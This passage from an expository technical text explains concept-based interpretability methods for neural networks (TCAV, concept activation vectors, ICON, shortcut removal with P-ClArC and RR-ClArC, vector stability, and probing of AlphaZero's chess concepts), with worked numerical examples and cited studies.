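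In the example with a correlation of 0.6, rulers alone would explain 0.6², or 36%, of the variance of a₁. But pigment explains all of it and has the larger weight, so ICON counts pigment first, and no variance is left for rulers to explain. Neither label predicts a₂, so its variance counts as unexplained. Since a₁ and a₂ have equal variance after rescaling, ICON would report 50% for pigment, 0% for rulers and 50% unexplained.

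The order matters a lot here. If rulers came first, they would get 36% of the variance of a₁ and pigment would get only 64%. When two concepts are correlated, the data don't determine which one the shared variance belongs to. Rane and colleagues give it to the stronger concept because this reduces false positives, but the same rule can hide a weaker concept that the network uses. ICON also can't correct for a concept that is missing from the list. If the analyst had labels for rulers but not for pigment, rulers would get the 36%, unless the outcome label took some of it. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend supplying every available label, including the outcome.

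### A simulation with 90 networks

Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on artificial images of coloured shapes. Because they controlled how the images were generated, they could keep a trained network fixed, change one concept at a time and measure the true share of each layer's variance that the concept accounted for.

Only 15 of the 100 concepts influenced the images. The other 85 had a true share of zero, although 60 of them were correlated with one of the 15. The researchers set up six versions of the causal relationships and trained 15 networks on each, 90 in total. For each network, every method got the same 500 images and 30 of the concepts.

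A method's error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated shares, so 0 is perfect and 1 is complete disagreement. In the two hidden layers before the output, ICON's median errors were 0.34 and 0.22. The best of seven other methods had errors of 0.52 and 0.39. At the final logit, a standard regression statistic did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15.

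ICON did better mainly because it assigned less importance to irrelevant concepts. When an irrelevant concept had a correlation of 0.6 with a relevant one, a linear probe assigned it 8 to 12 times as much importance as when the two were uncorrelated. For ICON the factor was at most 1.2. Still, an error of 0.34 means that ICON misallocated about a third of the importance. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to probes and CAVs because they aren't designed to estimate shares of variance, and Rane and colleagues point out that part of the measured error comes from this difference in scale.

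The true shares show why the variance of a hidden layer can be misleading. Thirteen of the concepts were visible in the images but had no effect on the outcome. In the earlier of the two hidden layers, these 13 accounted for 72–84% of the total importance, depending on the version. At the final logit, they accounted for only 1–2%. Even with perfect estimates, an analyst who looked only at that hidden layer would attribute most of the importance to concepts that barely affected the networks' answers.

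### An artefact that the classifier had never met

For a more realistic test, Rane and colleagues took the ISIC 2019 photographs, removed all 795 in which a microscope lens was visible, and trained a VGG-16 classifier on 80% of the rest. The classifier therefore could not have learned to associate the lens with melanoma. They then pasted an artificial lens into some of the melanoma photographs in the test set. They made nine versions of the test set, with the lens in 10% to 90% of the melanoma photographs, and the correlation between lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94.

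A good method should assign the lens no importance near this classifier's output. In the last two layers, ICON gave it less than 1% in all nine versions. The linear probe's figure rose with the correlation and reached 12%. Two kinds of CAV score stayed high throughout and varied without following the correlation. This fits the ruler example, where a weaker correlation lowered the probe's accuracy but left the TCAV score at 1.

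The CAV figures are not raw TCAV scores. Rane and colleagues converted each score like this:

importance = |TCAV score − 0.5| / 0.5

A score of 0.5 becomes 0, while scores of 0.8 and 0.2 both become 0.6. Each result was then divided by the total for all 18 labels, which were nine artefacts and nine diagnoses. If all 18 were equally important, each would get 5.6%. The probe's 12% is about twice an equal share and doesn't mean the lens explains 12% of the classifier's behaviour. The second kind of CAV score is converted in the same way, but its vector comes from subtracting averages instead of fitting a classifier.

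The conversion can also overstate importance near the output. Nearly linear layers there push TCAV scores towards 0 or 1, and the conversion turns both values into the maximum importance of 1, however small the effect is. Rane and colleagues tested CAVs on the last two layers, where this problem is likely to be worst, so their results are stronger evidence against reading TCAV scores as amounts of importance than against CAVs in general.

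They tested an artificial timestamp the same way, on a classifier that had learned to use the lens. The timestamp was in none of the training photographs but often appeared with the lens in the test photographs. ICON again gave it less than 1%. One CAV score stayed at about 9%, and the other ranged from 0.5% to 11% across test sets, although the classifier was the same.

A method that always gave a result of zero would pass both of these tests, so ICON must also be able to detect a real shortcut, which is a feature that tends to accompany the right answer in the training data but has no real bearing on it. Rane and colleagues trained nine more classifiers, with the lens in 10% to 90% of the melanomas in the training set. In the final logits, ICON's figure for the lens rose from about 0% to 43% across the ten classifiers. As a check, they compared each classifier's accuracy on test photographs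 with and without the lens. The lens raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points for the classifier with the weakest shortcut and by 7.0 points for the one with the strongest.

A figure of 43% therefore doesn't mean that 43% of the classifier's accuracy comes from the lens. It is also a share of the explained variance only. At every hidden layer examined, about 80% or more of the variance was unexplained, and ICON can't distinguish whether this is because the list of concepts was incomplete or because the network encodes some concepts nonlinearly.

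All ten classifiers in the detection test were run on the same test set, in which the correlation between the lens and melanoma labels was only 0.30. An auditor's data will often contain the shortcut as strongly as the training data did. At a correlation of 0.94, only about 12% of the variance in the lens label is independent of the melanoma label (1 − 0.94² ≈ 0.12), so ICON could attribute most of the effect of a real shortcut to melanoma itself. Rane and colleagues have shown that ICON raises few false alarms at high correlations, but not that it still detects shortcuts there. All their evidence comes from one preprint by the method's developers, who also ran the competing methods.

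### Changing the input

Because the first classifier's training data contained no lens, Rane and colleagues assumed that the lens had no importance for it. But a network can respond to features that were absent from its training data. A dark ring around a mole might raise or lower the melanoma logit because it resembles something else. A direct test is to paste the lens into a photograph, change nothing else, and compare the logits before and after. Any difference is caused by the lens, regardless of what the lens is correlated with in the rest of the data.

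ICON and probes can't establish this because they only detect patterns across the photographs an analyst has. The TCAV score involves a small, artificial change to the activations, in a direction that may represent pigment instead of rulers. Editing a photograph avoids this ambiguity if the edit looks realistic and alters only one thing. But it doesn't show where in the network the effect arises, so concept scores can still be useful for comparing layers.

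If the analyst doesn't know which feature to edit, they can use a counterfactual explainer, a program that searches for a small, realistic change to an image that changes a classifier's answer. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) gives an example with a classifier that sorts faces into smiling and not smiling. In its training data, the smiling faces usually had a bolder watermark. The explainer changed the answer to "smiling" for one face by editing the mouth, and for another by making the watermark bolder while leaving the mouth alone. The second result suggests that the classifier relied on the watermark.

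Some concepts, such as a person's sex in a brain scan, can't simply be edited on their own, so researchers have to change the training data instead. Rane and colleagues trained a network to recognise binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. According to ICON, sex explained more of the variance in the network's output than any other concept. When they retrained the network on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, so most of its apparent ability to detect binge drinking had depended on that correlation.

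They used another check for a network that estimates people's age from brain scans. After age itself, the probe ranked employment status highest, which is unsurprising because older people are more likely to have retired. ICON gave employment status almost no importance. They then used a statistical test to find which of eight concepts were still related to the network's estimate after controlling for age and the other concepts. Three concepts, not including employment status, had small but significant relationships with the estimate. These were the three that ICON had ranked highest after age.

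### Removing a shortcut with a CAV

If a CAV can represent a shortcut, an engineer can try to use it to make the network ignore the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tested two methods of this kind. P-ClArC (projective class artifact compensation) inserts an extra step after the chosen layer that changes the activations from a to

a′ = a − (v · a)v + (v · z)v

where v is the CAV and z is the average of the activations for images without the shortcut. This gives every image the same position along the CAV, so the later layers can't use that direction to tell images apart. RR-ClArC (right reason class artifact compensation) adds no such step. It trains the network further with a penalty proportional to the square of the conceptual sensitivity, which pushes the network to respond less to the CAV.

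Both methods need a CAV that contains the shortcut and nothing else. Suppose a₂ in the skin example is 1 when there is a ruler and 0 when there isn't. With rulers in 40 of the dark photographs and 10 of the pale ones, subtracting the averages gives (0.6, 1), or about (0.51, 0.86) after dividing by its length. This vector mixes pigment with rulers. If P-ClArC used it, the difference in a₁ between a dark mole and a pale one would shrink by about 26%, so the correction would remove useful information.

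Delzer and Bender recommend fitting the CAV to images from a single class, in which the useful feature should no longer vary with the shortcut. If all the images show dark moles, a₁ is 1 with or without a ruler, so the difference between the averages is (0, 1), which represents only rulers.

To make the task hard, they gave most of their datasets 800 training images, with only eight for each of the rarest combinations of class and shortcut, such as a smiling face with a faint watermark. They measured accuracy separately for the four combinations and averaged the results, so a network that relied on the shortcut couldn't score well just by getting the common combinations right. The table shows three of the nine datasets they tested, along with the mean of all nine. In "Squares", the network judges the brightness of a small square, and the shortcut is the background's brightness. In "Tissue",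 it judges whether a sample contains cancer, and the shortcut is the colour cast of images from different hospitals. In "Follicles", it judges how mature an ovarian follicle is, and the shortcut is the follicle's size.

| Method | Squares (symmetric) | Tissue (asymmetric) | Follicles | Mean of nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51.1% | 75.4% | 72.5% | 64.7% |
| Retrain the last layer on balanced data | 52.1% | 81.8% | 82.7% | 68.8% |
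| Give more weight to the worst combinations | 61.3% | 81.0% | 79.2% | 71.3% |
| P-ClArC | 78.6% | 81.5% | 76.6% | 75.2% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.6% | 75.1% | 79.8% | 78.9% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 94.5% | 75.4% | 83.9% | 84.1% |

("Symmetric" means that the shortcut went with one class and its absence with the other. In the asymmetric version, the shortcut was rare in one class and evenly split in the other.)

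Both CAV methods helped on average, and P-ClArC improved the result on every dataset. But the corrected networks were still unreliable. On a symmetric version of the smiling faces, RR-ClArC raised accuracy for the worst combination from 7.3% to only 32.6%.

The best method overall, counterfactual knowledge distillation, changes the training images instead of the activations. A counterfactual explainer edits each image until the network changes its answer, and a teacher checks whether the right answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the edited image goes into the training data with its original label. The teacher in these experiments was a network trained on balanced data, an advantage many engineers wouldn't have. Bender also helped to develop the method, so the study is not an independent test of it. Each dataset had only one starting network, so small differences between methods may be due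 to chance.

The CAV results in the table depend on correct labels for the shortcut, which an engineer often won't have. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the tests with labels they got by grouping saliency maps with similar patterns. Automatic grouping rarely worked, so they mostly drew the groups by hand on two-dimensional maps, including t-SNE maps. For four of the nine datasets, the labels were too poor to use. On the follicles, RR-ClArC with these labels reached only 68.8%, worse than no correction. In one of the face datasets, where the intended shortcut was the person's sex, the maps often grouped the photographs by background colour instead.

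## The "striped" vector computed again: how far the vector depends on the analyst's choices

The vector for "striped" depends on which random pictures the analyst uses and how many, which layer they read, and how they fit the direction. A colleague could reasonably choose differently and get a different vector. This matters more to an engineer who uses a CAV to remove a shortcut, because the vector has to point the right way. An analyst who only reports a TCAV score can tolerate a less precise vector, as long as the signs of the sensitivities are correct.

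### More random pictures

Wenkmann and Garreau study how much the vector changes when an analyst draws new random pictures. They keep the concept pictures fixed and let the number of random pictures, N, grow, because random pictures are the easier ones to get. For CAVs from logistic regression, they prove that as N grows,

√N (w_N − w_∞) → a normal distribution with mean 0 and covariance Σ

Here w_N is the classifier's weight vector before it is divided by its length, and w_∞ is the vector it approaches. Because the error multiplied by √N has a fixed spread, the error shrinks like 1/√N and its variance like 1/N. Ten times as many random pictures therefore reduce the variance to a tenth. Among other things, the proof assumes that w_N converges to a limit and that the random pictures surround the average concept picture on all sides in activation space.

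To check the result on ResNet-50, they used pictures of striped, zigzagged and dotted things with between 10 and 300 random photographs. For each N they computed 50 vectors and added up the variances of all the coordinates, then repeated the whole experiment ten times. They fitted a curve of the form a/N + b to the results, averaged over the three textures:

| How the vector is fitted | Earlier layer | Later layer |
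|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 7.71/N + 0.0999 | 5.58/N + 0.0643 |
| Linear support vector machine | 3.01/N + 0.488 | 2.12/N + 0.538 |
| Difference of averages | 7.24/N + 0.0106 | 4.13/N + 0.00000003 |

Wenkmann and Garreau conclude that the variance falls roughly as 1/N, and they found the same trend in networks that process text, tables, and images with captions. But the constant b, which would be zero under a pure 1/N law, is far from negligible for two of the methods. Under that law, going from 10 to 300 random pictures would divide the variance by 30. In the fitted curves for the earlier layer, the variance is divided by about 21 for the difference of averages and by 7 for logistic regression. For the support vector machine, the default in Kim and colleagues' software, it falls only from 0.79 to 0.50. Perhaps 300 pictures are too few to test a result about very large N. The fitting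 procedure also involves some randomness, which more pictures might not remove.

The concept pictures are a second source of variation. Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, treat both sets of pictures as random draws. If the analyst subtracts averages, the covariance of the resulting vector is

Σ_random/N + Σ_concept/n

where n is the number of concept pictures and each Σ describes how widely that kind of picture scatters in activation space. Suppose both kinds scatter equally, with a total variance of T. With 50 pictures of each, the vector's variance is T/50 + T/50 = 0.04T. With 5,000 random pictures and the same 50 striped ones, it is about 0.02T. A hundred times as many random pictures have only halved it, and no number of them could get it below T/50.

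Wenkmann and Garreau hold the concept pictures fixed, so their theorem leaves out the second term. In separate experiments, they varied the number of concept pictures and found that larger sets generally gave more stable vectors. They also warn that a large set can still represent the concept badly, as a set of only zebra pictures would for "striped".

### Why the score can keep changing

A more stable vector does not always give a more stable TCAV score. In many of Wenkmann and Garreau's tests, the variance of the score fell at first and then levelled off, even while the vector kept getting more stable.

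They attribute this to images whose conceptual sensitivity is close to zero. Suppose the vector approaches (0.6, 0.8) as N grows, and an image has the gradient (4, −3). Its sensitivity to the limiting vector is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. A vector computed from a finite N will be slightly off, which makes the sensitivity slightly positive or slightly negative, and the TCAV score counts only the sign. More random pictures bring the sensitivity closer to zero, but its sign is still random. If a fifth of the class's images have gradients like this one, their signs all flip together, and the score can change by 0.2 from one run to the next.

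The variance persists however large N becomes only if the sensitivity to the limiting vector is exactly zero, which should be rare in a real network. But a small sensitivity can have nearly the same effect. Suppose it is 0.01, and new random pictures shift it by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1/√N. The sign is then wrong 43% of the time with N = 300, and still wrong 16% of the time with N = 10,000. The graded votes of α-TCAV reduce the problem, because a sensitivity near zero counts as about half a vote whether it is positive or negative.

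How much this matters varies a lot. For the three textures at the earlier layer of ResNet-50, with logistic regression, the fitted curve implies that the score's standard deviation falls from about 0.07 with 10 random pictures to 0.04 with 300, and that more pictures would barely lower it. Few conclusions would depend on a difference of 0.04. But Wenkmann and Garreau also tested a small network that predicts people's incomes from census data. For the concept "male", with a support vector machine, the curve for one hidden layer levels off at a variance of 0.098, a standard deviation of 0.31. An analyst could get a score of 0.8 in one run and 0.5 in the next.

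An analyst can reduce the variance by averaging the scores from retrained vectors, as Kim and colleagues do. If one score has variance σ², the average of s independent scores has variance σ²/s. An analyst with 2,000 random pictures therefore gets a steadier score by averaging 20 runs of 100 pictures each than from one run with all 2,000. Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed this by dividing 2,000 pictures into different numbers of sets.

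The sets of random pictures shouldn't be too small, though, because averaging over runs removes scatter but not bias. If every image in a class has a sensitivity of 0.2 to the limiting vector, the score should be 1. But with 10 random pictures per run and the same standard deviation of 1/√N, each image's sensitivity comes out positive only 74% of the time, so the average score stays near 0.74 however many runs the analyst adds. With 100 per run, it is about 0.98.

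If the analyst needs a stable vector, for example to remove a shortcut, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend subtracting averages and using as many random pictures as is practical. For a stable TCAV score, they recommend several runs with a modest number of random pictures in each. They don't recommend one number for all cases because the right number depends on the network, the layer and the software.

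### Which pictures to contrast with

Large N brings the vector close to a limit, but the limit depends on what kind of pictures the random set contains. For the difference of averages, Schnoor and colleagues write the expected vector as

μ_concept − μ_random

where each μ is the average activation of all the pictures that the analyst might have drawn for that set. The random pictures influence the vector as much as the striped ones do.

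In a hypothetical layer, a₁ responds to stripes and a₂ to outdoor scenes. The striped pictures average (0.9, 0.5). A random set drawn from a broad mixture of photographs averages (0.1, 0.5), and the difference is (0.8, 0), which represents only stripes. If the analyst instead draws the random set from mostly indoor photographs, it averages (0.1, 0.1). The difference is then (0.8, 0.4), so the vector for "striped" also represents the outdoors. This vector would be just as stable from run to run. Schnoor and colleagues call the choice of contrast pictures "rather arbitrary" and show that someone could exploit this dependence to manipulate TCAV scores.

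Analysts differ on this choice. Pfau and colleagues, for example, fit each vector against pictures of the other concepts under test rather than random pictures. Changing the source of both sets can also have a large effect. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, Ramaswamy and colleagues showed in 2023 that vectors for the same concept can have a low cosine similarity if they come from different collections of example pictures.

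Nicolson and colleagues ran into the problem with a ResNet-50 they had trained to recognise melanoma. They wanted vectors for the signs that dermatologists look for, such as irregular blood vessels, and had photographs in which experts had labelled each sign as regular, irregular or absent. When the contrast set was random photographs, the classifiers got only 50–65% of new pictures right, where guessing would give about 50%. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the contrast set was pictures without the sign.

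The second set of vectors had a different fault. "Regular blood vessels" had a negative or zero cosine similarity with every other concept except its opposite, "irregular blood vessels", where it was 0.11. Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared contrast set caused this. That makes sense, because both groups differ from pictures without visible vessels in the same way, by showing vessels. To capture regularity, one could fit regular vessels directly against irregular ones, as in Kim and colleagues' relative CAVs.

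Little of this could be seen in the TCAV scores. Many were consistent across layers with either contrast set, and the irregular signs scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect. Nicolson and colleagues nevertheless decided that neither set of vectors could produce meaningful scores. An analyst who had looked only at the scores would probably have reported that the network uses the same signs as a dermatologist.

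### The best separating direction

Even with ideal pictures, a classifier may find a direction other than the concept's own, because its job is to separate the two sets as well as possible. Suppose a layer has two activations:

x₁ = signal + noise
x₂ = the same noise

The signal is 1 in pictures with stripes and 0 in the others. If the noise in each group takes the values −2, 0 and 3, the points with stripes are (−1, −2), (1, 0) and (4, 3), and the points without are (−2, −2), (0, 0) and (3, 3). Neither activation alone separates the two groups. But x₁ − x₂ is 1 with stripes and 0 without, so a classifier with the weights (1, −1) makes no mistakes.

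Adding stripes to a picture raises x₁ by 1 and leaves x₂ unchanged, so the signal's direction is (1, 0). The classifier gives x₂ a negative weight because x₂ helps cancel the noise, even though x₂ alone contains no information about stripes. The classifier's vector, (1, −1), is the better choice for detecting whether a picture has stripes, but it is the wrong direction for measuring how the output changes when stripes are added.

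The mistake can reverse a TCAV score. Let the logit be x₁ + 2x₂, so its gradient is (1, 2) for every image. The sensitivity along (1, −1), before dividing by the vector's length, is 1 − 2 = −1, so the score is 0. The sensitivity along (1, 0) is 1, so the score is 1. The second score is correct because adding stripes raises this logit by 1.

The difference of averages avoids the error. The points with stripes average (1.33, 0.33) and those without average (0.33, 0.33), so the noise cancels and leaves (1, 0). Pahde and colleagues proposed pattern-based CAVs for the same reason. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, explain the idea as turning the classifier's task around. A classifier predicts the label from all the activations together, and so can use one activation to correct another. A pattern-based CAV predicts each activation from the label:

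activation = label × v + constant

The computer chooses v to minimize the squared errors. Each coordinate of v measures how much the corresponding activation changes with the label, regardless of the other activations. In the example, only x₁ changes. Schnoor and colleagues show that the result is the difference of averages. The same holds for FastCAV, a recent method that draws a vector from the average of all the pictures to the average of the concept pictures. When the two sets are the same size, this vector is half the difference of averages, so it points in the same direction.

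A difference of averages picks up anything that accompanies the concept, which classifiers don't do to the same extent. In the skin-cancer example with an activation for rulers, the difference of averages was (0.6, 1), because rulers and dark pigment tended to occur together. A classifier could have found (0, 1), since the second activation alone separates the pictures perfectly. However, a classifier can also pick up noise that it needs to cancel, and which fault is worse depends on the pictures.

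In practice the two directions may not differ much. Wenkmann and Garreau report that the methods they compared gave very similar vectors. Schnoor and colleagues' algebra suggests this is partly because ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, approaches the difference of averages as the penalty grows. Analysts commonly use such a penalty because layers have many more activations than there are pictures.

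### Concepts without a single direction

All these methods assume that some direction leads from pictures without the concept to pictures with it, but there may be no such direction. Suppose a layer has two activations, and the striped pictures lie near (1, 1) and (−1, −1) while the others lie near (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, and both average (0, 0), so the difference of averages gives no direction either. The layer still contains the information, because the product of the two activations is positive for striped pictures and negative for the rest.

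Crabbé and van der Schaar proposed concept activation regions in 2022 for cases like this. As Wenkmann and Garreau explain, the method replaces the linear classifier with a kernel support vector machine. A kernel is a formula for how similar two points are, for example one that gives 1 when they coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The classifier scores a new point by adding up its similarities to the training points, with positive weights for those that have the concept and negative weights for the others:

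score(a) = c₁k(a, a₁) + c₂k(a, a₂) + … + b

Here k is the kernel, a₁, a₂ and so on are the training points, the c's are the weights and b is a constant. The region where the score is positive can be curved or consist of separate pieces. In the example, it would have one piece around (1, 1) and another around (−1, −1).

The direction perpendicular to the boundary of such a region changes from place to place, so an engineer who wanted to add or remove the concept would have no single vector to use. A region is also weaker evidence about the layer than a vector, for the same reason that a complicated probe is weaker evidence than a simple one. In Wenkmann and Garreau's tests, the time needed to compute a region grew with the square of the number of random pictures, while the time for the linear methods grew in proportion to that number. The regions did become more stable with more random pictures,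 much as vectors do.

### The choice of layer

An analyst who fits "striped" at two layers gets two vectors that can't be compared coordinate by coordinate, because the layers have different neurons. Nicolson and colleagues therefore compare their effects. If f is the part of the network that turns the activations a of an earlier layer into those of a later one, they call the vectors v₁ and v₂ consistent when

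f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

for every input. In words, pushing the earlier layer along its vector has the same effect as pushing the later layer along its own.

This works if f is linear, but it can fail with even a single ReLU. Suppose v₁ adds 1 to a number just before a ReLU. If the number is 2, the output rises by 1, from 2 to 3. If it is −0.5, the output rises by 0.5, and if it is −3, the output stays at 0. No fixed v₂ can match all three changes. Nicolson and colleagues prove that consistent vectors can exist only if f is a linear function plus a function that repeats exactly with every step of v₁. They think a network is unlikely to have that form.

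They then measured the mismatch for "striped" in ResNet-50, with pushes of about 1% of a typical activation's length. The vectors for stripes matched each other better than random vectors did. A computer search for the best v₂ reduced the mismatch further but could not eliminate it. The researchers also generated images that lie far along the vectors, which give an idea of how the vectors differ. For "car", the images from earlier layers showed box-like shapes, and those from later layers showed recognisable sections of cars.

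Nicolson and colleagues tested how this affects TCAV scores in ResNet-50 and in a small network they had trained on Elements, their collection of artificial images. Each Elements image contains four objects, each with a colour, a shape and a texture. In the small network, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" at one layer and a negative influence at the next, although classifiers could detect crosses with over 93% accuracy at every layer tested. In ResNet-50, stripes raised the logits for "tiger" and "leopard" at layers near the output but not at earlier layers.

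Contradictions like these were in the minority. Nicolson and colleagues summarise the agreement between layers with a number that is 1 if a concept's scores all fall on the same side of the average score for random vectors, and 0 if they split evenly. The mean was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for 96 pairs of concept and class in ResNet-50. But 23% of the Elements pairs and 14% of the ResNet-50 pairs had values of 0.5 or less, so at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. Nicolson and colleagues recommend fitting vectors at several layers. When the scores conflict, an analyst shouldn't report only the layer with the clearest result.

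### Position in the picture

In many image classifiers, each layer has a list of numbers for every position on a grid, describing that part of the image. A CAV has one coordinate for each number at each position, so it can represent, for example, stripes on the left rather than stripes in general.

Nicolson and colleagues check for this by computing the length of the CAV's section at each grid position. A 7 × 7 grid gives 49 lengths, which can be displayed as a small heat map. Parts of the image where the length is near zero contribute almost nothing to the conceptual sensitivity.

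When the researchers greyed out the middle or the edges of striped pictures, the heat maps of the resulting vectors changed to match. With ordinary striped pictures, the average over 30 vectors was even, but individual vectors had uneven patterns that varied with the random set, which is another reason not to rely on a single vector.

The effect can also be useful. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on Elements with classes such as "striped triangles on the left", and fitted separate vectors for stripes on the left and stripes on the right. For that class, the left-hand vector had a high TCAV score, while the right-hand vector's score often didn't differ significantly from those of random vectors. Comparing the two showed that the network's response to stripes depended on their position, which they couldn't have seen with an ordinary "striped" vector.

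In the melanoma network, the heat map for "dark borders" was strong only along the top edge, although a dark border can be on any side. To remove this bias, the researchers flipped the example pictures at random. Flipping improved the classifier's accuracy but barely changed the heat map, so the network itself seems to encode the borders unevenly. For rulers, the flipped pictures gave a higher score than random vectors at one layer and a lower score at another, although the classifiers' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. Nicolson and colleagues sensibly drew no conclusion about rulers.

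### Concepts that overlap

Nicolson and colleagues call a concept's vector entangled with a second concept if pictures that show the second concept also lie farther along the vector than pictures that don't. To study this, they trained three networks, each on a different version of Elements. In the first version, colour and shape were independent. In the second, only triangles could be red, but they could also be other colours. In the third, all triangles were red and nothing else was.

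The vectors for "red" and "triangle" had no positive cosine similarity in the first network and a small one in the second. In the third, their similarity was almost as high as that between two vectors for the same concept. Vectors for mutually exclusive colours often had negative similarities, so the vector for "red" also meant "not green" and "not blue".

For the class "striped triangles", only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers of the first network. In the second network, "red" also had high scores. Nicolson and colleagues regard this as misleading, because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles and so was unlikely to be using colour. The argument isn't conclusive, because every red object in that version of Elements was a triangle, which made red evidence for the class. A network could give red some weight and still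 recognise green triangles. Recolouring a green triangle red and comparing the logits would settle whether the network uses colour.

They recommend computing how similar the vectors for related concepts are and checking whether the results make sense. In ResNet-50, the vector for "sidewalk" was similar to those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Many of the hedges in the example pictures grow beside a path or road, which would explain the last similarity.

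Erogullari and colleagues found the same kind of overlap in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes. The vectors for "beard" and "necktie" point in similar directions, presumably because both sets of examples consist largely of men. They propose fitting all the vectors together and penalising any pair that isn't at right angles:

total loss = fitting error + α × (sum of the squared cosine similarities between different vectors)

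The full formula also keeps each vector's length close to 1. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. The sum counts each pair of vectors twice, once in each order, so a pair with a cosine similarity of 0.6 contributes 2 × 0.6² = 0.72. A pair at right angles contributes nothing. The analyst can give extra weight to particular pairs, such as "beard" and "necktie".

On two image classifiers, the method made the vectors almost perfectly perpendicular within 300 rounds of fitting. To check that the vectors still represented their concepts, the researchers measured how often a picture with the concept lies farther along the vector than a picture without it. On average, this measure stayed nearly the same. It improved slightly with a mild penalty but fell sharply with a very large α. The change varied by concept, with the largest gain for "pale skin" and the largest loss for "young".

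Making concept vectors perpendicular is convenient, but the network may not encode the concepts that way. If it encodes two concepts along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which are 53 degrees apart, turning both vectors equally until they are perpendicular moves each about 18 degrees away from its correct direction. "Beard" and "moustache" are related in meaning as well as in the photographs, so some overlap between their vectors may be correct. For such pairs, an analyst might do better to leave the vectors unchanged and report the overlap.

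The corrected vectors helped remove a shortcut. Erogullari and colleagues added a timestamp to 40% of the photographs of blond people and to only 0.5% of the others, so that a classifier for blond hair would learn to rely on the timestamp. They also placed a white box in half of the photographs with a timestamp and in 10% of those without one. When they applied P-ClArC with the ordinary timestamp vector, accuracy improved slightly on photographs with timestamps but dropped significantly on clean ones, because the correction also removed useful information. With the perpendicular vector, the classifier did well on both. However, separating the two vectors required labels for the box as well as the timestamp, so it would not have been possible if nobody had noticed the box.

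## AlphaZero: chess concepts found in a network that taught itself

The networks in the earlier sections learned from examples that people had labelled, so it is not very surprising that they encode ideas people have names for. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself, without any human games or programmed advice such as keeping the king safe.

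AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a chess position and produces a probability for each possible move, along with a value between −1 and 1 that estimates the result of the game. The search uses the network to evaluate many continuations before the program moves. During training, the network learns to predict the search's move probabilities and the results of the games.

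In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) examined the network without the search. They saved copies of it, called checkpoints, over a million training steps to see when, and at which layer, a concept became decodable.

### Concepts as functions of a position

To get a vector for stripes, an analyst has to collect striped pictures, and the vector depends on which pictures they choose. In chess, a short program can often check whether a concept is present. McGrath and colleagues therefore define a concept as a function that takes a position and returns a number. For example, the function for "bishop pair" returns 1 if the player to move has bishops on both light and dark squares, and 0 otherwise. Other functions return a quantity, such as the difference in the number of pawns.

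The researchers wrote 116 such functions and took others from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for concepts such as king safety, mobility and threats. Stockfish also combines the values of these formulas into a total score for the position.

The positions came from 100,000 human games. For each concept, the researchers trained a linear probe on up to 100,000 positions by minimising

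prediction error + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … )

where the w's are the probe's weights and λ is a constant. The second term pushes many weights to exactly zero, which makes the probe sparse. The researchers fitted a new probe for every concept, layer and checkpoint, using logistic regression for yes-or-no concepts and linear regression for quantities.

They tested the probes on 30,000 other positions. For yes-or-no concepts, they used balanced sets and rescaled the accuracy so that guessing scored 0. For quantities, they used the fraction of variance explained:

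r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

Suppose three positions have scores of 1, 2 and 3, and a probe predicts 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The squared errors add up to 0.5, and the squared distances of the scores from their average add up to 2, so r² is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. A probe that always predicted the average would have an r² of 0.

A high r² could have causes other than training, so McGrath and colleagues included three controls. They fitted probes to the raw input, because a probe can compute some concepts, such as the number of pawns, directly from the board. They also fitted probes to an untrained network, because even layers with random weights can rearrange the input so that a concept is easier to read. Finally, they tried to predict random labels, and the probes scored zero everywhere.

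### When and where the concepts became decodable

For many concepts, the scores were low at every layer until about 32,000 training steps. After that, they rose quickly over the first layers and levelled off around layer 10 of 20. For Stockfish's total score, the most accurate probe was at layer 10 after a million steps.

Some concepts became harder to decode as AlphaZero improved. The probes' scores for Stockfish's "threats" rose and then fell during training. After 100,000 steps, Stockfish's material score, which adds up the values of the pieces, became less predictable from the later layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline with depth in a chess transformer with 270 million parameters. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, compared with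 only 50–65% in deeper layers. A falling score doesn't necessarily mean that the network has lost knowledge, because a stronger player may judge threats differently from Stockfish's formula.

McGrath and colleagues also looked at the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of them the probe was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen as part of an exchange. AlphaZero's network may take the capture into account before it happens, while Stockfish's formula doesn't have to, because Stockfish's search automatically looks further ahead during exchanges. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network would benefit from predicting what comes next. This hypothesis fits another result, that the score for "the opponent threatens checkmate in one move" kept rising through the layers instead of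 levelling off.

### From decoding to evaluation

Dividing each probe's weight vector by its length gives a concept activation vector. But McGrath and colleagues did not compute the directional derivative of AlphaZero's outputs along these vectors, so they did not produce TCAV scores. The probes show only that the concepts can be decoded from the network's activations, and the researchers say that such methods reveal correlation rather than causation.

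They examined the link to the output in a different way, by predicting the network's value for a position directly from the concepts:

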